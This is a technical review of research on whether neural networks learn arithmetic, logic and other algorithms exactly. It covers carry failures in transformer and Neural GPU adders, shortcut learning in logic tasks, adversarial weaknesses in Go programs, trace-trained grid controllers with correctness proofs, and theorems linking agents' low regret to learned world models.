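*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a real adder of this kind, a one-layer transformer trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. It wrote its answers from left to right, so it had to work out the carry into each digit before writing the digits to the right. To predict a middle digit, it combined that column with the two columns to its right. Quirke and Barez predicted from this mechanism that the network would fail when a carry had to pass through several columns, and experiments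 confirmed the prediction. The network could add 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555. A strict two-column rule would fail on 1.35% of random five-digit sums, which fits the accuracy of about 99% that later work reports for this design.

Some general-purpose language models have a similar weakness. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They propose that, when adding, the two models that write one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, look only one column ahead for a carry and guess if that column's digits sum to 9. In 147 + 255, the middle digits sum to 9, so the model would have to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

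The researchers calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. But this calculation treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to about 95%. Their better evidence comes from five sets of 100 problems, each with a different pattern of carries. The models did well on the three sets where one column determines the carry and struggled on the two where it does not.

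### The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU's trouble with long carries is a useful test of the sceptical view because the network looked exact at first. It writes the whole input onto a grid and repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours, with more updates for longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. Their best networks made no errors in any test, even on numbers with 2,000 bits. They trained 729 networks for each task, with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few worked at that length.

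A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested such networks on unusual inputs. Binary adders typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than 20 columns. In random binary numbers, a column passes a carry along half the time, so even among pairs of 2,000-bit numbers, only about one in 2,000 contains a carry that long. Most decimal adders became unreliable after about six columns, and a decimal column passes a carry along only a tenth of the time. Since 2^20 and 10^6 are both about a million, both kinds of adder failed at carries of roughly equal rarity, as one would expect if the frequency of examples limited what they learned.

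The training sample does not fully determine how good a rule a network learns, because chance in the optimization also matters. Price and colleagues used the same procedure to train a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, it was between seven and nine columns. Another 5.5% handled at least 33 columns, and the best handled 112. The researchers estimated that producing a network able to carry through 1,000 columns would take about 200 million attempts.

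A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy could also multiply 2 by 2, but failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2. With this padding, one network got 38 of the 100 products of single digits wrong. Different networks failed on different padded products, so combining several networks could remove these errors, but not the errors on long carries, which all the networks shared.

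### Logic problems from two sources

Arithmetic is unusual because anyone can tell which inputs will be hard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in simple logic in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem gives some facts, some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a statement to prove. The exact method is to apply the rules to the known facts repeatedly until nothing new follows. A problem's depth is the number of successive steps it needs, from 0 to 6. The researchers constructed by hand a set of weights that lets BERT, a transformer language model, solve every such problem, so the network was large enough to solve them exactly.

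They then trained BERT on problems from two random generators. The rules-first generator draws facts and rules at random and works out which statements are true. The labels-first generator decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that agree. Both can produce any problem in the domain. For each generator, the researchers used 560,000 problems, divided equally among the seven depths and split into training and test sets. The networks answered the following percentages of test problems correctly:

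| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A network that had learned the exact method would score 100% in every row. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more often true in problems with many rules. A network can use this correlation without proving anything. The researchers could rebalance their data to weaken this feature, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all at once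 is infeasible.

The disagreement bound explains only part of this result. At depth 2, the labels-first network got about one in 1,000 new labels-first problems wrong. Its training set had tens of thousands of problems at that depth, so it should have contained dozens that the network gets wrong. The sample could distinguish the exact rule from the shortcut, but the network still learned the shortcut. The theorem does not show that this will happen, and whether it does depends on the learner. When György and colleagues trained a different transformer on rules-first problems with every reasoning step written out, it scored 100% on new rules-first problems and 99.9% on labels-first ones. They still do not count this as exact learning.

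### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, reduced the problem to a task that requires one bit of memory. A sequence consists of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. After a read, the correct bit is the one that followed the most recent write. For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the correct bit is 0.

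The training sequences each had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". The researchers tested the networks on sparse sequences, with 98% ignore instructions, and on dense ones, with only 10%. Both kinds can occur in training but are extremely rare. Among read instructions late in a training sequence, about one in 38,000 has no write in the previous 100 instructions. In a sparse sequence, more than a third have none.

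Transformers could seem perfect on new sequences from the training distribution, yet they made scattered errors on sparse and dense sequences. The researchers trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, settings and random starting points. Some changes reduced the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but only training on the rare kinds of sequence came close to eliminating errors. A small LSTM, an older recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs after training on a twentieth of the data.

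The LSTM's success counts against a simple version of the sceptical view. The 16 million published training sequences contain thousands of reads that must reach back more than 100 instructions, so the data held enough information. A recurrent network's bias suits this task because it can store the bit in its state and keep it unchanged until the next write. A transformer has to find the latest write again at every read. As the sequence grows, its attention may spread over too many positions or concentrate on the wrong write.

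As with the logic problems, a suitable transformer exists in principle. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that, for any maximum length n, a two-layer transformer with a modified position encoding can solve the task with accuracy above 1 − 1/n^100 on all inputs up to length n. But the theorem does not show that training will find such weights. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) still describes transformers as often failing the original task, and notes that state space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, can represent its solution exactly.

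### Superhuman Go programs

In a two-player game, the opponent helps choose the input distribution, so a rare weakness may matter a great deal. Go programs learn mainly by playing against themselves and are far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a strategy that reliably beats KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The attacker gets the program to form a ring of connected stones, which it wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save them. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. The attack can succeed even when KataGo's search makes 10 million visits to positions before each move.

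In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from positions with the ring. KataGo then stopped losing to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture in time because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at a moderate search depth.

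For another defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it. After nine rounds, the program beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, then beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search depth. It used another variant of the ring that a human would find only slightly different. The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which is built around local patterns, with a transformer. Ring attacks beat that too, so the original architecture was not the cause.

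Unlike in the earlier cases, nobody knows the perfect move in most Go positions, so the researchers could not test for exactness. Instead, they looked for blunders that a human would not make and for attacks that took little compute to train. Even by this lower standard, excellent average play did not reliably predict worst-case play. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spots as the program may never exploit them.

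### Adding the rare cases

The obvious reply is to train on the rare inputs more often. The probability that two rules disagree on a sample depends on the training distribution, so a developer who knows where the rules differ can raise it. For some learners, a carefully chosen training set can be very small. György and colleagues prove that 2d + 2 examples can be enough for a maximum-margin classifier on d-bit inputs.

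Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, repaired the faulty adder partly by changing 60% of the training data to include more of the cases that earlier networks had got wrong. To produce long carries, they altered random digits so that more columns summed to 9. They also added subtractions with negative answers and problems in which the two numbers were equal, since an early network had written the difference of equal numbers as −000000. For six-digit numbers, equal pairs rose from 0.0001% of the problems to 0.6%.

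Of 46 networks trained for addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million test problems. Of these 29, 27 could add, and the researchers found components of a single exact method in all 27. For each column, the network computes whether the digits definitely produce a carry, definitely do not, or sum to 9, in which case they produce a carry only if they receive one. It resolves the columns that sum to 9 using lower columns, as far back as necessary.

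Better data alone did not achieve this. Giving a one-layer network more long carries made it learn faster but did not lower its loss. It also needed a second layer, so the original fault came from too few computing steps as well as too few examples. The test also does not establish exactness, because a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all nine others occurs in only about one in 2.2 billion random ten-digit sums. A million random problems would almost certainly not include one.

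György and colleagues mainly reply that developers have to know where the gaps are. They describe current practice as a cycle in which someone finds a new kind of failure, developers add data to fix it, and someone then finds another, similar failure. They accept that this cycle might eventually produce a training set good enough for exactness, but see no guarantee that it will.

The experiments mostly support them, even where researchers knew a good deal about the gaps. Price and colleagues added long carries to the Neural GPU's training data, which contained numbers of up to 20 digits. The networks then usually handled carries through 20 columns but not 30. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture that included both sparse and dense sequences. Errors became far rarer, but only six of 25 networks made no errors the researchers could detect. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on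 problems from both generators, and it scored 95.6% on new problems of depth 6 from the same mixture. When they changed the labels-first generator slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, the score at that depth fell to 55.2%.

Oversampling works best when people understand the correct rule well enough to list its difficult cases. Quirke and colleagues could do this because addition has a known algorithm, and a short program can check any answer. KataGo's developer had no such list and added the ring positions only after an attacker had found them.

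## The view that exactness needs richer supervision or built-in structure

Papazov and colleagues add intermediate steps to each training example rather than adding rare cases to the training set. They argue that gradient descent can learn exact algorithms if the learner sees every step of a procedure and not just its result. Other researchers keep ordinary examples but build part of the procedure into the network, which leaves fewer wrong rules for it to learn.

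### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive input-output examples of an unknown function one at a time, with every input eventually appearing (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025, *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*). After each example, the learner proposes a program. It learns the function *in the limit* if, after finitely many mistakes, it settles on a correct program for good. Gold proved that, even with unlimited examples, no algorithm can do this for every function that a computer can calculate on all inputs.

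For any learner, the proof constructs a function that the learner fails to learn. The function assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number, and the learner sees the values in order. Suppose we have fixed the first few values and the learner currently proposes a program P. We could continue the function with only zeros or with only ones. Both continuations are computable, so a successful learner would have to settle on a correct program for each. These two programs must differ, so at least one is not P. Therefore, if we try longer and longer runs of zeros and of ones, we will find a run that makes the learner change its proposal. We add that run to the function and repeat. The resulting function is computable because the learner is an algorithm and each search ends, but the learner never settles on a program for it.

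Gold also showed that the barrier remains even if the learner can choose its inputs. But the theorem concerns the class of all computable functions and does not rule out learning addition. Papazov and Flammarion prove that inputs and outputs are enough to learn narrower classes, such as all functions computable in polynomial time. The learner tries the possible programs, starting with the smallest, and discards any that give a wrong answer or exceed a time limit. Without a time limit, it could not tell a slow program from one that never stops.

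An execution trace avoids Gold's barrier because it reveals how many steps each computation took. Papazov and Flammarion prove that even a rough upper bound on the number of steps would be enough, so full traces provide more information than is needed to avoid the barrier. In practice, traces help by making the search easier, since trying every program takes time at least exponential in the size of the target. But Papazov and Flammarion also prove that no algorithm can learn every step-by-step procedure from a set of traces whose total length is polynomial in the size of the procedure. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether gradient descent can learn *useful* procedures from a few traces.

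### Arithmetic on a grid

Papazov and colleagues connect a small network, the controller, to a grid of cells that grows as needed. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The grid stores everything that grows with the input, so the controller needs only a fixed amount of memory. The training traces come from a hand-written expert that does schoolbook arithmetic on the same grid. They include the symbols the expert reads and writes and the moves it makes, but not its internal state, which the learner has to work out.

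The expert for binary addition takes the digits of the second number one at a time, starting from the right, and adds each to the matching column of the first number. If this produces a carry, the expert enters a state in which it moves left, replacing each 1 with 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank cell and writes a 1 there. The same rules apply however many columns the carry crosses, so every step in a long carry also occurs in short sums. The expert has 11 states and four symbols, so its whole procedure fits in a table of 44 entries, even though it adds numbers of any length.

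The controller's memory is a list h of d numbers. For each symbol x it has three matrices, A[x], B[x] and C[x], and at step t it calculates

h(t) = A[x] h(t − 1), write scores = B[x] h(t − 1), move scores = C[x] h(t − 1).

The controller then takes the write and the move with the highest scores. Training adjusts the matrices so the scores match the expert's next action. If one number in h is 1 and the rest are 0, the position of the 1 can stand for a state, and A[x] can move the 1 to the next state. A controller with d numbers in h can therefore reproduce any expert with d states exactly.

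The following table describes the most successful training runs. Lengths are per number for arithmetic, and the last task is explained below.

| Task | Expert's states | Training traces | Longest training input | Longest input tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
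| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Running other programs | 15 | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

These controllers made no errors at the longest lengths tested, which the researchers had set in advance. The arithmetic tests at each length used ten random pairs of numbers. They also used every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999…9 and 111…1, because the Neural GPU had failed on inputs of this kind. The expert takes 70 steps to add 111 and 111 in binary, but adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010, and the controller had to get every one right.

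The method often failed, though. Of the nine training schedules tried for each arithmetic task, five reached the limit in binary addition, five in decimal addition, three in binary multiplication and two in decimal multiplication. All nine binary adders passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, so the four that fell short failed only on repeated digits. Longer training did not always help. One binary adder passed the random tests at 5,000 digits after 200,000 updates, reached only 1,258 digits after 300,000, and passed all tests at 5,000 digits after 400,000.

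Two standard kinds of recurrent network also reached the limits for binary addition and multiplication when they replaced the controller. The recipe therefore does not depend on this particular controller, but these were selected runs, so they do not show how often such networks succeed.

### A controller that runs other programs

The last task in the table is the most ambitious. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a set of rules, and for any algorithm, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. In this task, the grid contains a Turing machine's rules and its input. The controller must learn to follow those rules, and so to act as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs.

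A controller with 4,335 parameters learned from 75 traces of five programs. It then ran those five and five new ones, including programs that reverse or copy their input, without an error on inputs of up to 500 symbols. The longest run took 15.3 million steps. The rule tables of two training programs also grew with the test, becoming much larger than any in the training traces. The controller needed no retraining for a new program, because the program is part of the input. All three controllers trained for 500,000 updates reached the 500-symbol limit on all ten programs.

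### Controllers that stop early

Short traces do not determine the algorithm, even if the training set contains all of them. Papazov and colleagues demonstrate this with a 14-state controller for binary addition that counts the digits of the first number as it passes them and stops if it reaches a fourth. It matches the expert step for step on all 196 pairs of numbers with up to three digits, but on 1111 + 1 it stops at the fourth step without finishing the sum. A similar controller for multiplication has 38 states and stops at the sixth digit.

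The disagreement mass between the expert and the faulty controller is zero under the training distribution, so no number of training traces could distinguish them. The successful networks must therefore have succeeded partly because of inductive bias. Their success is not explained by a lack of capacity to represent the faulty solutions. One set of experiments used a variant of the controller whose matrices hold probabilities, with two or three times as many numbers in its memory as the expert has states. These networks had room for the faulty solutions, but five out of six still reached the limit in binary addition, as did five out of six in binary multiplication.

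The source of this bias is unknown. The experts have fewer states than the faulty controllers (11 versus 14, and 32 versus 38), which would fit a preference for small solutions. But Papazov and colleagues warn that state count may not be the kind of simplicity that training favours. Traces therefore reduce how much the bias has to supply, but training still depends on it.

### From tests to proofs

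A controller that works at 5,000 digits could still fail at 5,001. Lemma 4.1 of Papazov and colleagues rules out a general method for calculating a length beyond which no further tests are necessary. No algorithm can take any two controllers and return a length such that, if they agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

The proof takes any program N and constructs two controllers that run N for as many steps as the input has symbols. If N halts within that many steps, the controllers differ in their last action. Otherwise they behave identically, so they agree on every input exactly when N never halts. An algorithm that returned a sufficient test length would therefore decide whether N halts, because comparing the controllers on inputs up to that length would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The lemma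 still allows a proof for a *particular* controller, but such a proof has to use the controller's structure.

A trained network is hard to reason about directly, so Papazov and colleagues first extract a table of states and transitions from it. One method runs the network on many inputs, records its memory at each step, and treats each group of similar memories as one state. If the same symbol leads to conflicting actions within a group, the method starts again with a stricter standard of similarity. The other method, for the variant with probabilities, continues training with a penalty that pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, then keeps only the most likely transition from each state.

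The researchers present eight proofs that extracted controllers match their experts on every valid input. Five cover tables from the grouping method, one per task, and three cover tables from the probability method, for binary addition, binary multiplication and the interpreter. Each proof divides the expert's procedure into phases and pairs each phase with the controller states that can occur in it. For every pair, it shows that each possible step produces the same write and move in both the expert and the controller and leads to another listed pair. By induction, the two agree for as long as they run. Binary addition takes about 50 such checks, and decimal multiplication takes 1,509. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked the arguments, and a program verified the individual steps.

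The extracted controllers differ from the experts. For binary addition, they have 22 or 17 states, depending on the method, while the expert has 11. One of the two extracted interpreters has no rule for starting on an empty input, so its theorem covers only inputs with at least one symbol.

These proofs show that the extracted tables are exact, but they apply to the networks only under further assumptions, because a network's memory consists of rounded numbers that might drift into behaviour missing from the table. For the grouping method, the assumption is that no further run would change the table. The evidence for this is stronger for binary addition, where the table stopped changing by the fourth of 100 runs, than for decimal multiplication, where it was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000.

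For the probability method, let ε be the furthest that the network's memory ever strays from the state in the table, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead of the correct action over any other. The network always acts as the table prescribes if

ε + 2ρ < μ.

The condition must hold at every step of every possible run. After the extra training, each transition in the arithmetic controllers assigned a total probability of less than about one in eight million to wrong states. But these small probabilities might add up over tens of millions of steps, so this figure does not bound ε. A developer who needs a guarantee can avoid the problem by running the extracted table instead of the network.

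### Earlier work with programs as supervision

Researchers had already proved that a controller trained with more detailed supervision was exact. In 2015, Reed and de Freitas introduced the neural programmer-interpreter, a recurrent network that carries out a task by calling named subprograms. Its training traces show which subprogram to call, with which arguments, and when to return. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), Cai, Shin and Song used traces in which subprograms call themselves on smaller parts of the problem. To add two numbers, for example, a subprogram can add one column and then call itself on the remaining columns.

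Recursion makes a proof possible because each call starts with a fresh memory. The network's behaviour in a call depends only on the small part of the problem that the call handles, and if only finitely many such situations exist, a computer can check them all. According to Papazov and colleagues, earlier work had used this approach to add 5,000-digit numbers after training on 200 traces with numbers of at most three digits, and had proofs for addition and several sorting tasks. Their own method no longer needs labels for the subprograms, and they extend the proofs to multiplication and a universal interpreter.

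According to Papazov and colleagues, *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that networks of unlimited width can, with high probability, learn from explicit instruction templates to execute the instructions exactly. The network needs retraining whenever the task requires more memory. The training experiments covered only permutations, because arithmetic would have required too many networks.

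### Building the procedure into the network

A designer can also put the structure into the architecture and train on ordinary examples. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* for logical expressions such as ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), where 1 means true and 0 means false. Their transformer has 280 adjustable parameters and applies the same layer repeatedly. The first pass evaluates both innermost brackets, leaving (1 AND 1), and the second gives the answer, 1.

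To find the innermost brackets, the network keeps a running count that rises by one at each opening bracket and falls by one at each closing bracket. The highest count marks the deepest level. Attention then collects the symbols inside each bracket at that level, and a small network looks up their value. Ito and colleagues prove that each pass lowers the expression's depth, meaning its number of bracket levels, by exactly one, so an expression of depth d takes d passes, however long it is. The proof assumes that every operation has its own brackets and that the order of the operands does not matter, which is true of AND and OR but not of subtraction.

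The theorems concern parameters that the researchers chose by hand, except in the lookup network, which they trained on its finite table. They also trained networks from random starting parameters on expressions of depth one and two. These networks generalized perfectly in tests on longer and deeper expressions, and also did so for modular arithmetic and nested list operations.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove a result about training itself. The task is to find the shortest distance from a source to every node of a graph whose edges have lengths. The standard Bellman-Ford algorithm starts with distance 0 at the source and a very large number elsewhere. It then repeatedly updates every node v by the rule

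new distance of v = minimum over u of (old distance of u + length of the edge from u to v),

where u ranges over the neighbours of v and v itself, with length 0. After K updates, each node has the length of the shortest route with at most K edges.

The model is a graph neural network, which updates a set of numbers at every node from the numbers at its neighbours. It has the same structure as the algorithm. A small trainable network replaces the sum in the brackets, the minimum is fixed, and a second trainable network processes the result. The training loss is the mean error on a small set of simple graphs plus a penalty of η for every nonzero parameter.

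Suppose the network has L layers, and each of the small networks inside it has m layers. Nerem and colleagues show that K updates of Bellman-Ford require N = mL + mK + K nonzero parameters, and that no network with fewer can achieve as low a loss. The lowest possible loss is therefore ηN. If training comes within ε of this minimum, with ε smaller than η, the network cannot have more than N nonzero parameters, because one extra would add η to the loss. The few numbers left to adjust must then be close to the Bellman-Ford values, or the error on the training graphs would be too large.

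If η is small enough, the network's distances on *every* graph are therefore within a fraction Mε of the correct K-step distances, where M is the number of nodes in the training set reachable from the source. Here a low average loss on a few graphs guarantees good results on graphs of any size, and a developer can check that the loss is low enough because its minimum is known. György and colleagues' lower bound does not apply because it concerns random examples, whereas these graphs were chosen to expose any departure from the algorithm.

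The guarantee holds only if the network reaches the minimum, and it excludes routes with more than K edges, which require more updates than the network performs. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach that minimum. A count of nonzero parameters is unsuitable for gradient descent, so the researchers instead penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values in their experiments. They report that the trained networks did extrapolate.

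### Chosen examples

A *teaching set* is a set of examples chosen to lead a particular learner to a particular rule. György and colleagues use a teaching set of 2d + 2 examples for a maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary between yes and no as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Such a set exists for every linear rule.

The smallest version of the comparison task, with two one-bit numbers, shows how this works. The target is "left is at least right". Suppose the learner sees three examples: (0, 0) and (1, 1) are yes, and (0, 1) is no. The maximum-margin classifier answers yes when

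2 × left − 2 × right + 1

is at least 0. This expression is 1 for both yes examples and −1 for the no example. For the unseen pair (1, 0) it is 3, so the answer is yes, which is correct. The two ties do most of the work, because they lie next to the boundary.

The general proof uses the same idea. The classifier's weights depend only on differences between the yes and no examples closest to the boundary, and a standard theorem about convex sets shows that d + 1 of these differences are enough. Each difference involves two examples, so at most 2d + 2 examples are needed. For two 32-bit numbers, d is 64, so at most 130 chosen examples can replace the more than two billion random ones that the lower bound requires.

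But the teaching set has to suit the learner as well as the rule. György and colleagues expect a multilayer network to do very poorly with the same 130 examples, and note that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to calculate. Training can also be slow. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy loss approaches the maximum-margin solution, but in their simulations it took a very long time to become exact, even with a good teaching set.

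For grid controllers, a natural teaching set would make the expert use every rule in its table. Papazov and colleagues have built such sets but not yet trained networks on them. Covering every rule may not be enough, because the faulty 14-state adder can use all of the expert's rules on short inputs and still stop early on long ones.

### How much the designer supplies

Sceptics can object that these systems succeed because their designers had already solved most of the problem. The following table lists what each system was given and what it had to learn.

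| System | What the designer supplied | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Grid controllers, Papazov and colleagues | The grid, a finite set of actions, and traces of a correct procedure; for the interpreter, also movable bookmarks | The hidden states and the rules for moving between them |
| Recursive programmer-interpreters, Cai, Shin and Song | The subprograms, their recursive structure, and traces of every call | Which call to make in each situation |
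| Logic transformer, Ito and colleagues | Repeated passes, running counts, selection of the deepest brackets, and separate attention within each | Which symbols to count, which should interact, and the value of each simple expression |
| Shortest-path network, Nerem and colleagues | The minimum over neighbours, the penalty on nonzero parameters, and chosen graphs | How to combine distances and edge lengths |
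| Maximum-margin classifier, György and colleagues | A linear form and examples chosen with knowledge of the answer | The weights |

The objection is strongest against the logic transformer and the shortest-path network. The algorithm for evaluating an expression is to work from the innermost brackets outwards, and the transformer's architecture already does this. In the simplest shortest-path network that Nerem and colleagues analyse, training only has to set five numbers so that the network adds each distance to an edge length without distortion. These results show that gradient descent can complete an algorithm exactly, which is a much weaker claim than that it can discover one.

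The grid controllers are a harder case for the sceptic. The same general design learned addition, multiplication and the interpreter, so little in the architecture is specific to arithmetic. The traces contain the whole procedure, but only as behaviour on short inputs. The learner had to infer hidden states from them and avoid solutions that stop early, and the controllers it found were organized differently from the experts. The interpreter also ran programs it had never seen.

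Traces are also not enough without suitable structure. György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic problems with every reasoning step written out, and it came close to exactness but did not reach it. The task was different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the grid, but it suggests that the supervision and the architecture both matter.

Training also needs some constraint beyond the data, because the data alone do not determine a rule. In grokked modular addition, that constraint came from weight decay and the network's general architecture. Here it comes partly from people who know the algorithm, which makes the method more dependable but narrower. The method can produce a network that carries out a known procedure exactly, but only if someone already has a correct procedure to demonstrate, and nobody has one for Go.

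## The view that average-case success already forces the structure

Papazov and colleagues try to make training produce an exact mechanism. Nayebi instead adapts a proof by Richens and colleagues to weaken the premise of a necessity theorem from low regret on every goal to low *average* regret over a suitable family of goals.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), or P for short. The agent always knows its current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

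Suppose that the agent makes no random choices and that its regret is at most δ on every goal of depth up to n. Its success probability is then at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Theorem 1 shows that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.007. With δ = 0.9, it is off by at most 0.022, and for any δ below 1 the error tends to zero as n grows. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if its regret stays bounded on all long goals. The model may omit rare events, though. With δ = 0.02, the error bound for a transition of probability 0.0001 is 0.00014, so the estimate could be zero.

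In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose that a sticking door opens on 30% of pushes. For each k, the agent must bet on whether 100 pushes will open the door at most k times or more than k times, and its first action shows which bet it has chosen. For k = 20, "more than k" wins 98% of the time. For k = 40, "at most k" wins 99% of the time. A perfect agent switches bets at k = 30, the median number of openings, which reveals the door's probability to within about 0.01. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but switching far from the median would give it high regret on some goal.

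The goals have to span several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals settled at the next step, its choices give no useful bound on any transition probability.

Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a similar theorem about changes to the environment in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes a decision that does not affect its surroundings, such as classifying an image. It has to adapt when an intervention changes those surroundings, for example by fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount. If the agent's regret stays below δ under every mixture of such interventions, then in almost all environments its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

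A causal model can contain more information than the transition probabilities. If two parts of the state change together, the same transition probabilities may be consistent with either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Both theorems assume bounded regret in every case they cover.

### Regret and wrong bets

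Nayebi uses the same bets but lets the agent choose at random. Let F(k) be the probability that at most k of n attempts at action a in state s lead to s′. The bet on "at most k" wins with probability F(k) at best, and the bet on "more than k" with probability 1 − F(k) at best. The margin, m = |F(k) − ½|, measures how far the bet is from a coin flip.

Let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse bet. If it makes no other mistakes, it succeeds with probability

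(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best achievable is ½ + m, so the agent's regret is

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

This is Nayebi's Lemma 1. With a margin of 0.25, the factor after w is 2/3, so an agent that chooses the worse bet 3% of the time has a regret of 2%. With a margin of 0.01, the factor is only 0.039, and an agent could choose the worse bet every time with a regret of less than 4%. Low regret therefore limits wrong bets only when the margin is large. On every bet with a margin of at least γ,

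w ≤ δ / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

To estimate P, an observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting "more than k" for every k from 0 to n, subtracts ½ and divides by n. In the door example, a perfect agent bets "more than k" for the 30 thresholds from 0 to 29, so the estimate is 29.5/100 = 0.295.

### The average-case theorem

Each wrong bet can shift the estimate by up to 1/n. For thresholds with a margin below γ, the proof allows the agent to be wrong every time. These thresholds all lie close to the mean number of successes, within t(γ) standard deviations, where

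t(γ) = √((1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)).

The standard deviation is √(nP(1 − P)), which is at most √n/2, so there are at most about t(γ)√n such thresholds. For all the others, Lemma 1 limits the probability of a wrong bet. Adding the two contributions, dividing by n and averaging over transitions gives Theorem 1:

mean of |P̂ − P| ≤ t(γ)/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/n).

The mean on the left weights every combination of s, a and s′ equally. On the right, δ̄ is an upper bound on the agent's average regret, with equal weight on every transition and threshold k. The cutoff γ can be any number between 0 and ½, and O(1/n) stands for terms that shrink in proportion to 1/n.

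With γ = 1/4, c(γ) is 2/3 and t(γ) is √3, or about 1.73. For n = 10,000 and an average regret of 0.02, the first term is 1.73/100, or about 0.017, and the second is 0.02 × 3/2 = 0.030. The mean error is therefore at most about 0.047, leaving out the O(1/n) term. Other values of γ hardly improve on this. The following table gives the same calculation for other cases:

| Attempts, n | Bound with average regret 0.02 | Bound with average regret 0.002 |
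|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.005 |

Longer goals help only up to a point. Moving γ towards ½ brings c(γ) closer to 1, but the bound never falls below the average regret. In the worst-case theorem, sufficiently long goals make the error arbitrarily small. A bound on average regret can't guarantee this, because the agent can concentrate its failures on a few transitions and fail there however long the goals are.

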